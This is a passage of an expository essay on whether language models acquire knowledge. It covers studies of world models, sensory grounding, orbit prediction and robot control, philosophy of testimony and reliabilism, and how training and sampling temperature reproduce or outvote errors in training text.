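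Training on moves helped with other questions about the board, though. After some further training to tell which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that had not first learned to predict moves. So it had learned a good deal about the board, but not all of it in a form it would use for a new purpose.

Ordinary text also contains traces of physical layout. Neighbouring cities share roads, weather and regional news, so their names tend to occur in similar contexts. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark in which projecting a language model's internal numbers for places onto a suitable plane produced a map of the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how models represent colour words with how people perceive colours, and found a partial match.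 Similarly, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, note that people born blind can respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

In these cases, one mainly learns relations from text, for example that orange lies between red and yellow, or that Maracaibo is west of Caracas. To say what colour the car outside is, one also has to see it or ask somebody who has.

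### Smell, touch and movement

Xu and colleagues measured which aspects of a concept language models pick up. They used two existing surveys in which people rated thousands of English words. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as emotional arousal and size. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. Someone might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

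Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images. They tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement, counting each model on each scale as one comparison.

| Kind of scale | Examples | No evidence of lower agreement |
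|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | emotional arousal, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | smell, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | hand and arm, torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. On touch, it agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another, although it has never touched anything. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely associated with vision. This association explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the gains, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. They suggest that what a model learns from images can carry over to related senses such as touch.

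But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that better training on text can also narrow the gap.

The models may have done poorly on movement because learning what an action involves requires a body. Or people may write less about what their arms and torsos do, in which case a model could learn it from better descriptions. Xu and colleagues offer both explanations, and their data are consistent with either. They also had to ask the models how human beings experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts people's reports of their experience. The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, so they are better evidence about which subjects are hard to learn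 from text than about how well current models perform.

### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, the same force that makes objects fall on Earth. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them.

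Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions. A transformer trained on these sequences predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the correct force for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system. Its force predictions for the other positions were poor.

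In a larger version of the test, with about 10,000 solar systems, researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the same program fitted the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

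Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 values without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models had learned from a lot of physics text. Evidently, a model can reproduce Newton's law when asked and still fail to recognise when it applies.

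It would be a mistake to blame the orbit model's failure on its lack of a body. Newton could not push a planet either. And Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent the force by changing its design, without letting it intervene in anything. They made three changes:

- The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so that neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead.
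- They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to cope with its own small errors.
- They let the model use only the last two positions, since Newton's laws need no more than that to determine the next one.

With all three changes, a simple classifier could predict the force from the model's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When the model could use the last 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the classifier could predict the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. This second model had in effect learned Kepler's solution, and it predicted distant positions more accurately than the model that represented forces.

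The reply has limits. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did. They also showed that the force can be read from the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a model would use it in a new task. Finally, Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they chose a window of two positions, and someone trying to discover the law would not have had that hint.

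If something knocked the planet off course, the old ellipse would give the wrong path, but the law of force would still apply. A model can therefore predict everything it has observed and still be wrong about the effects of an intervention.

### Cameras and robots

When Bender and Koller published the octopus story in 2020, most language models accepted only text. Models that also accept images soon followed, but at first they had trouble applying what they had learned about objects. In *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024) asked several models how to climb a two-metre platform using two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. A small version of LLaMA 2 suggested standing a cube on the sphere. LLaVA, which also received a picture of the scene, made similar mistakes.

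Current models do far better, though still unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and on average these models had an 86 per cent chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each.

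Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the questions included an image. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The test favours people over models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. Even so, the people answered only 91 per cent correctly, and they saw only one question from each group.

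Other studies also find that perception is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, and attributed 53 per cent to errors in perception and 5 per cent to errors in abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something that the image did not show directly. But few simple images are too hard for every model. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of people answered correctly. All eleven of the strong models tested solved the same 261, and only two questions were too hard for nine or more of the models.

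An image gives a model current evidence, but the model may not follow it. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces the camera while the eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra was asked three times where the person was looking, and each time it answered that the person was looking towards the observer. People who face a camera are usually looking at it, so the model may have given the usual answer instead of the one the picture showed, though one example is not enough to establish the cause.

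Cameras supply only sensory input, but language models can now also control robots, which lets them act and see the result. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised every task five times and then faced ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. It could carry over lessons from failed attempts only in the notes and code it had written during practice.

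A simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put into it. If they got the friction of a dishcloth wrong, a model that practises there will learn the wrong friction. Trials with physical robots do not have this problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent of its attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second on the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots.

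Some of the bodily skill in these results may come from outside the model. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Touch also mattered less than some roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer recalls assuming that a robot would need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both using cameras alone, but they learned from the hand movements of people who operated them by remote control.

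Some language models therefore now have physical contact with the world, but a sceptic can still object that it comes after they have learned language. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* contrasts them with children, who learn concrete words while handling the things the words describe and then build abstract ideas on top. A language model learns all its words from text first and connects some of them to cameras and motors later. The robot results show that a system trained in this order can carry out some tasks with a real robot, but not that the order is harmless. The weaker premise of the sceptical argument, that a model has not perceived or acted on *most* of what its text describes, is still true.

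### Which facts depend on interaction

Interaction matters most for facts about particular things here and now. A model cannot work out from text written last year whether steam is rising from this mug or the milk in this fridge has gone off; somebody or something has to look, smell or measure.

Physical interaction matters a good deal for knowing how things behave when handled, such as how hard one can squeeze an egg. People have written some of this down, but the results on movement suggest that they have left out a lot. Establishing general claims about causes, such as that filters remove lead, usually requires someone to intervene, but a model can learn from written reports of other people's experiments.

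Physical interaction would help a model less with dates and capitals. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because the law says so, and a robot would learn this better by reading the constitution than by photographing the parliament building. Simón Bolívar was born in Caracas in 1783, which no sensor can observe now. Historians rely on records for such facts, and a model with a body would have to as well. Those records did begin with physical contact, though, since people witnessed the birth and wrote it down.

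Theorems depend on interaction even less. Reynolds points out that standards of proof matter more in mathematics than perception does. Kelly and colleagues contrast the mistakes models made in their test with successes in mathematics, such as progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. AI helped make that progress, and a computer formally verified it. A model that miscounts coffee mugs can still produce a correct proof, because the proof does not depend on anything the model has seen.

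A system can intervene and learn from failure without a body. In an example from Reynolds, a model writes a function, runs it, learns from the error message that the function failed, and corrects the code.

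## Can a model inherit knowledge from the people who wrote its training text?

A model can test a function by running it, but it cannot find out in that way where Simón Bolívar was born. For most of history, geography and medicine, a text-only model has nothing to go on except what people have written. The argument that this can give it knowledge has three premises:

1. Much of the training text records justified true beliefs.
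2. Training makes the model's answers depend on that text.
3. This dependence preserves truth, and perhaps justification as well.

*On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) defends an argument of this kind. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge people use to gain more knowledge. Newton, for example, inferred the law of gravity from Kepler's ellipses without repeating the Tycho Brahe observations that Kepler had relied on. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5 °C but not the experience that taught him this.

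Gomes and Shyam see no reason why a model could not acquire knowledge from text if knowledge can outlive the experience it came from. They ask how the octopus's access to life on land differs from our access to viruses and quarks, which nobody perceives with unaided senses. They limit the claim to knowledge that sentences can express, so it does not cover knowing how to ride a bicycle.

### What the writers knew

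The first premise is plausible for an atlas or a laboratory report, but the training text also contains novels, rumours and propaganda. Krzanowski and Lipińska describe it as a mixture of truths, errors, fantasies and lies. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" and "Charles Dickens lived in Doughty Street" have the same form, although only Dickens existed. Nothing in either sentence shows whether its writer knew it, guessed it or made it up.

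The surrounding text often indicates what kind of document a passage comes from. Novels contain dialogue and scientific papers contain reference lists, so a model can learn to continue them differently. Propaganda is harder to identify because its writers deliberately imitate honest news reports. Krzanowski and Lipińska ask how a model without an external standard could select the right view, and the answer depends partly on how training weighs conflicting text.

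Even if much of the training text is accurate, its errors are not spread evenly across subjects. A billion accurate sentences about chemistry do little to help a model answer a question about a miracle cure if the people selling the cure wrote most of the text about it.

In another respect, the premise is stronger than necessary. A journalist may copy the melting point of lead from a handbook without knowing whether it is right, but the journalist's sentence is still a good source if the figure traces back to someone who measured it.

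### A teacher who does not believe the lesson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case of this sort from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to children. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. The children believe her. Lackey thinks they can come to know this from Stella, but one common view of testimony implies that they cannot, because it holds that speakers can pass on only what they know.

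Some philosophers have responded with a weaker rule, which requires only that the first speaker in the chain know the fact by some means other than testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule in its *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The biologists who wrote Stella's textbooks presumably met this requirement. The rule suits the argument about language models because it allows any number of copyists who don't know the fact between the biologists and the model. Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to the weaker rule too.

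If Stella can pass on knowledge of something she doesn't believe, perhaps a machine with no beliefs can do the same. Baggio argues that it can in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, using an imagined diagnostic program, HealthBot-X. A patient has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years. The program uses his symptoms, scans and medical history to suggest stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. His doctors confirm the diagnosis. Baggio thinks the program plays the same part as Stella, because a source has to do its job well within a system of reliable practices but doesn't have to believe what it passes on.

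The doctors' knowledge may come from the patient's blood, however, rather than from the program. Baggio considers this objection, but the replies are mainly about teachers and textbooks and do not resolve it for the antibody test. Stella also chose to teach from the textbooks rather than from her own convictions, and a model is comparable to her only if its training reliably has the effect of a similar choice. Even then, the children, not Stella, come to know about evolution. A source that gives others knowledge it lacks is useful, but such a case cannot show that the source itself has knowledge.

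### What survives training

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since training fits the weights to the text. The third premise is much more doubtful, because an answer can depend on true sentences and still be false. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program turned a true sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is still meaningful but is false. Similarly, a model trained on one laboratory report of 3.2 mg of lead in sample A and another of 0.4 mg in sample B may output that sample A contains 0.4 mg.

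Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than particulars such as exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. If so, a model can handle a well-documented field competently while inventing the references a reader would need to check its answers. Reynolds does not measure this, and allows that names and sources sometimes survive.

Retractions show how the loss can happen. Suppose a journal publishes a drug trial in 2015 and retracts it in 2018. Anyone who opens the paper on the journal's website sees the retraction notice. In the training text, the paper and the notice may be separate documents, and training rewards the model for predicting the paper's sentences just as much as if the paper had never been retracted. The retraction affects the model's answers about the drug only if some text connects the notice to the paper, and articles that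 cited the trial before 2018 don't mention the retraction.

Someone who loses the source of a claim also loses one way to judge how far to trust it. Kepler rejected one orbit because it missed Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He could do so only because he knew that the positions were Brahe's and that Brahe's errors were smaller than eight minutes.

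On the inheritance view of testimony, a hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence. If you prove a theorem and tell me the result, my belief rests on your proof, even though I have never seen it. Justification might still survive training in this way, with the model inheriting the evidence of the people who wrote its text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for this view. One detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem to have good reason to believe them, but if you had inherited their evidence, it would point to two different people. Training text comes from many writers whose evidence conflicts like this, so a model seems to inherit their conclusions without the evidence for them.

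Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that models reliably pass on information whose grounds people established in advance, but have no reflective grasp of those grounds. Hila worries that people who rely on such answers will stop grasping the grounds too.

An experiment on older models illustrates how a model can adopt an answer along with bad reasons for it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions with explanations that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. Its accuracy rose from 67 to 85 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle such lucky evidence badly. However, GPT-3.5 did respond to the difference in quality, since its stated confidence averaged 0.84 with these explanations and 0.94 with proper evidence.

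### Does trust need independent grounds?

People also accept most of what they read without checking it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that "there is no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). He treated it as ordinary induction, in which we infer that a report is probably right because past reports usually were.

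Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, and that these reasons must not themselves come from testimony. For example, you can believe a friend who tells you about a new puppy because the last time she told you about one, you visited and saw it. A text-only model can compare a text only with other texts, so by the reductionist standard it has no good reason to accept any of them.

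The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that people could not meet this standard either. I may ask Bill whether Alice is reliable, and then ask Carly about Bill, but unless I check something myself, the process is either circular or endless. And nobody has time to check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, much like perception and memory. If so, failing to verify the atlas does not disqualify a model from having knowledge, since most people learn from atlases without verifying them.

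Even on this more generous view, a hearer loses the right to trust a speaker when there is reason for doubt, and some philosophers add that the hearer must watch for such reasons. Lackey describes a man, Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Critics of the idea that testimony always transmits knowledge deny that Quinn knows this.

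Pretraining is uncomfortably like Quinn, because better predictions reduce the penalty whether the text is true or false. But the trained model need not be like Quinn, since it may call a claim a hoax if enough of its training text rejects the claim. This doesn't settle whether the model is following the truth or only the majority.

Most people can also check some claims in ways that a text-only model cannot. Someone who finds that an atlas is right about the ten towns they know has some reason to trust it about Kazakhstan. This does not verify the atlas, but it means their trust is based partly on something outside the text. A model with search can choose newer texts, but it is still comparing texts with other texts. A model with a camera could, in principle, check the atlas against a street sign.

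### Witness, library or instrument?

On the assurance view, hearers have reason to believe a witness partly because she vouches for what she says. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that assertion is an action only a moral agent who can take responsibility for it can perform. On their account, a machine's outputs are not testimony, even when they take the place of a person's. Reynolds agrees that a model inherits the products of testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies.

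The missing assurance may not matter much for whether anyone can learn from the output. Lackey imagines Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend has assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, she seems to have equally good reason to believe the shop is open. A language model is in Evelyn's position with most of its training text, which people wrote for other readers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) argues for treating AI systems as testifiers despite the differences, since people have to decide which artificial experts to rely on, just as they do with human ones.

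People learn from libraries even though a library, like a language model, doesn't guarantee that what it contains is true. Lederman and Mahowald used this comparison to explain how a model's words could have meaning, but it works less well for knowledge. A book keeps its author, date and edition, and a librarian can move it to the fiction shelves or attach a note about an error. Training keeps no general record of this kind, and many of the sentences a model produces don't appear in any book.

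Comparing a model to an instrument better explains why one might trust it. A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading depends on the temperature, and people rely on it because somebody has checked it against a standard. Testers can similarly measure how often a model is right about capitals or drug doses. However, a thermometer responds to the current temperature. Reynolds contrasts a value from a working laboratory test with one copied from yesterday's database. The answers of a model with fixed weights are more like the copied value.

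### Which process has to be reliable?

Reliabilism is the theory of justification that most supports the claim that a model can inherit knowledge, because it allows a belief to be justified by a reliable process even if nobody can state reasons for it. Gomes and Shyam appeal to reliabilism when they say that people, by training a model, have supplied a reliable causal connection between facts and the model's internal states.

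But any answer comes from a process that one can describe in many ways, and the descriptions can have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose that a model without search answers 1,000 questions. (The numbers are invented.) Of these, 900 ask for well-known facts, and the model gets 882 right. The other 100 ask for a citation on a narrow subject, and it gets 20 right. One of those 20 correct citations could come under any of these descriptions:

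| Description of the process | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 902 of 1,000 | 90.2% |
| Producing a citation without search | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Producing this particular citation | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A reliabilist has to say which description of the process to use before seeing whether the answer is right. Otherwise any true answer could count as the product of a reliable process.

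Reynolds proposes describing the process by the records, tools and checks it uses. A system that retrieves medical guidelines may be reliable on questions the guidelines cover, but that is no reason to trust it about a patient's potassium level this morning, which requires a blood test. Reynolds accepts that a careful reliabilist could reach the same verdict. To be worth adopting, the proposal has to predict how well systems do on new tasks, and the experiments that would test this have been designed but not run.

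If something like this is right, a model could know the capitals but not the citations. It would be odd to say this of a person who gave both answers with the same confidence, because people usually remember where they learned a fact, or at least notice when they are guessing.

### Do models meet any definition of knowledge?

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One requires true belief but not justification, another requires both, and others appeal to intellectual virtue or successful prediction. The loosest, as Krzanowski and Lipińska summarise it, counts a model as knowing any statement it generates, true or not. By that standard, a model could know the false statement that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete.

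Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions they preferred and whether language models know anything. Models have improved greatly since then, but a philosopher who thinks that knowledge requires a mind has no reason to change their answer to the second question just because models make fewer mistakes.

Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that models fail all three conditions of justified true belief. In their view, a model does not evaluate truth, because measures such as predictive accuracy guide its output. It also has no beliefs, because they define belief as a mental state, which machines do not have. Finally, they argue that a model's written reasoning shows how it formed an answer but not whether the answer is correct. They call what models produce "knowledgeS", or simulated knowledge, and consider it a category mistake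 to treat it as human knowledge.

Their point about truth is the easiest to answer, because the truth condition applies to the proposition. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true whether a person or a model outputs it. If a model cannot evaluate truth, that is a problem for its justification.

The disagreement about belief is partly about what the word means. Gomes and Shyam would say that a model believes Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election if it consistently denies that she won. For Krzanowski and Lipińska, believing something means assenting to it, and consistent answers are not assent. More accurate models would not settle this. Krzanowski and Lipińska also require a knower to possess the reasons that justify its belief. They acknowledge that machines could have knowledge under reliabilism, but they leave such theories out of their argument, so their conclusion holds only for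 knowledge that requires possessing those reasons.

Gomes and Shyam also argue from how people use AI output. People have learned more by using chess strategies and protein predictions that AI systems produced. If all evidence is knowledge, and these outputs served as evidence, then they were knowledge.

A case Baggio takes from the philosopher Ted Warfield suggests that this conclusion is too hasty. A man's watch shows 2:58 when the time is 2:57, and he concludes from it that he is not late for a meeting at seven. He knows he is not late, but he does not know that it is 2:58, because it isn't. People can therefore gain knowledge by reasoning from a belief that is not itself knowledge. A chemist who follows up a model's suggestion may gain knowledge in the same way.

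### Inherited and live connections

A distinction from Reynolds makes the third premise more precise. Propaganda shapes a model trained on it just as science does, so a text's influence on a model is not enough to connect the model to the facts. For an inherited connection, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability, people must have corrected the text against the facts, and the effects of those corrections must survive text selection and training. For a live connection, a mistake that arises now must be able to affect the model's output now.

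The condition about corrections is necessary because people revise texts for all sorts of reasons. Imagine a state newspaper that revises its harvest figures whenever they fall short of the official plan. A model trained on its archive inherits the effects of many corrections, but they were all meant to match the plan rather than the actual harvest. Doctors, by contrast, have adjusted thermometers, thresholds and estimates of normal body temperature by checking each against the others, and what they now write about fever reflects these corrections. A model trained on their writing can inherit them, unless older figures outweigh them in the training text.

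Kazakhstan's capital shows how an inherited connection can work well and then fail. In March 2019 the government renamed the city from Astana to Nur-Sultan, after Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had just resigned as president. In September 2022 it changed the name back. Suppose three models without search have each learned the name in use when their training data ended.

| Training data end | Answer | In January 2022 | In December 2026 |
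|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Astana | false | true |
| June 2021 | Nur-Sultan | true | false |
| June 2023 | Astana | model did not exist | true |

The model whose data end in June 2021 got the correct name through the inherited connection. The government changed the name, editors corrected their maps and encyclopedias, and the corrections reached the training text. (Assuming the model learned the new name is generous, because two decades of text used the old one.) The model's answer stayed true until September 2022 and then became false, although the model had not changed. The editors corrected their pages again, but too late for its training. Asking the model a hundred times would not reveal the mistake, since every answer would come from the same outdated text.

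The oldest model is right again, but only by coincidence. If the government had chosen a third name in 2022, this model would still answer "Astana". Someone who tested both models today would mark the oldest one right and the June 2021 one wrong, even though the June 2021 model inherited the more recent correction. A single correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model is connected to the facts.

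More training of the same kind would not make the connection live. Developers could reward a model for matching a list of capitals, and this would correct its mistakes. But as Reynolds points out, such a check works only while it runs, and it leaves behind another inherited connection. Rewarding the model for matching a list from 2021 would make it more likely to answer "Nur-Sultan".

A system that searches current news before it answers can find the new name. A user can also supply it by writing that the city is called Astana again. If the user is right and the model accepts the correction, it will answer correctly for the rest of that conversation. But unless the system stores the correction and loads it later, the next person who asks will get "Nur-Sultan".

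## What does training do with text that mixes truth and error?

Training fits a model's weights to both true and false sentences. Some texts disagree because a fact changed, as the name of Kazakhstan's capital did, and others because some of their writers were wrong. A user who asks a question still usually gets one answer. Whether that answer is true depends on how many writers got the fact right and whether the others all made the same mistake.

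### Prediction reproduces the mixture

Suppose that 100 web pages contain the words "The bridge opened in", followed by a year. Fifty pages give 1932, thirty give 1931 and twenty give 1923. (The example is invented.) If a model gives these years the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average penalty over the 100 pages is

−(0.5 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.2 log q₃).

| Probabilities for 1932, 1931 and 1923 | Average penalty |
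|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.55 |
| one third each | 1.10 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |

A model that is nearly certain of 1932 gets a small penalty on the fifty pages that give that year and a large one on the other fifty. Its total penalty is higher than that of a model that treats the three years as equally likely. The penalty is lowest when the model's probability for each year matches that year's share of the pages.

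Moving a tiny amount of probability from 1931 to 1932 lowers the penalty in proportion to 0.5/q₁, the share of pages that give 1932 divided by the probability of 1932. It also raises the penalty in proportion to 0.3/q₂, the same ratio for 1931. The move therefore lowers the penalty overall whenever the first ratio is larger than the second. At the minimum, no move between any two years lowers the penalty, so the ratio must be the same for all three. Since the shares and the probabilities both add up to 1, that ratio is 1, and each year's probability equals its share of the pages.

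The penalty depends only on the text, so the best predictions are 50, 30 and 20 per cent even if the bridge actually opened in 1931.

Real models only approximate this ideal, since they have limited data and use the same weights for every subject. They also predict the year from all the text that comes before it. If local archives mostly give 1931 and travel blogs mostly give 1932, a model can reduce its penalty by favoring 1931 after text that reads like an archive and 1932 after text that reads like a travel blog. The wording of a question can therefore affect which year a user gets.

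### Choosing the likeliest answer

A system that picked years in proportion to these probabilities would answer "1932" half the time. Developers can make it pick the most likely answer more often by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

At a temperature of 0.25, the power is 4, so the three probabilities become 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, which add up to 0.0722. Dividing each by this total gives about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100 per cent, so the system in effect gives only the answer found on the most pages.

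| Temperature | 1932 | 1931 | 1923 | Wrong answers if the bridge opened in 1932 | Wrong answers if it opened in 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes most of the errors if the most common answer is true, but if that answer is false, it removes most of the correct answers and raises the error rate from 70 to 89 per cent. A low temperature also makes the system repeat itself, so a user who asks five times and gets "1932" each time learns little more than which year most pages give.

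### When the vote beats every voter

A model that learns only by imitation might seem unable to outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when it can. They consider several experts who answer questions, and a model that learns from all their answers in equal parts. With unlimited data, the model's probability for answer y to question x becomes the average of the probabilities with which the k experts would give it:

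f̄(y | x) = (1/k) [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)].

They prove four propositions about this model:

1. If the model picks answers in proportion to these probabilities, it never scores higher than the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores.
2. At a low enough temperature it scores higher than the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the likeliest answer would do so.
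3. One expert is enough, provided that the expert is right apart from random slips.
4. Several experts are also enough if each is right about a different subject and guesses at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of those subjects.

A small example illustrates the first and last propositions. Three experts take a multiple-choice test with four options per question and equal numbers of questions on law, medicine and music. Each knows a different subject perfectly and guesses on the other two, so each scores (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3, or 50 per cent, on average. Averaged across the experts, the right option on any question also has a probability of 50 per cent, and each wrong option has about 17 per cent. A model that learns these probabilities scores 50 per cent, like the experts, if it picks options in proportion to them, but 100 per cent if it always picks the most likely option.

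Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small transformers, with 50 million weights each, to continue lists of moves from games on the website Lichess. Like Othello-GPT, these models were not given the rules or a board. One learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's playing strength from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

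At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. The third showed no such improvement over the players in its training data.

The gains came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then lose the game with one blunder. Different players make different blunders, so the model gives each blunder a lower probability than the sensible move, and at low temperature it plays the sensible move.

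Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its players were too alike. In positions that came up often, players in the 1500 group chose more similar moves than players in the weaker groups. Players rated 1000 may differ from players rated 1500 mainly in how often they slip, whereas players rated 1500 mostly lack some of the knowledge that players rated 2000 have. A vote can correct occasional slips, but it can't correct errors that come from ignorance the voters share. This explanation fits the results, though three models are too few to establish it.

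### Voting needs independent errors

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described the general principle in 1785. According to his jury theorem, if voters choose between two answers, and each independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 75 per cent with 11 and 98 per cent with 101. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

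Independence matters a great deal. Suppose 101 people write about the bridge, and each looks up the date in the town's records with a 60 per cent chance of reading it correctly. The majority will almost certainly be right. But if 60 of them copy the date from the same encyclopedia article, the majority will give that article's date, whether or not it is correct. If the article's author had a 60 per cent chance of being right, so does the majority.

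Much of the writing on the web is copied or paraphrased from other writing. Developers usually delete exact duplicates from training data, but sixty paraphrases of one article remain as separate texts, and the model reduces its penalty by predicting each of them. The number of texts that repeat a claim can therefore be much larger than the number of people who checked it.

The distribution of errors in training text can matter as much as their number. If a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common even when most pages are wrong. Suppose that 30 per cent of pages give the right year for an event, and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong years. Each wrong year then appears on only 7 per cent of pages, so the right year is the most common. If all the mistaken pages give the same wrong year, that year is the most common, at 70 per cent.

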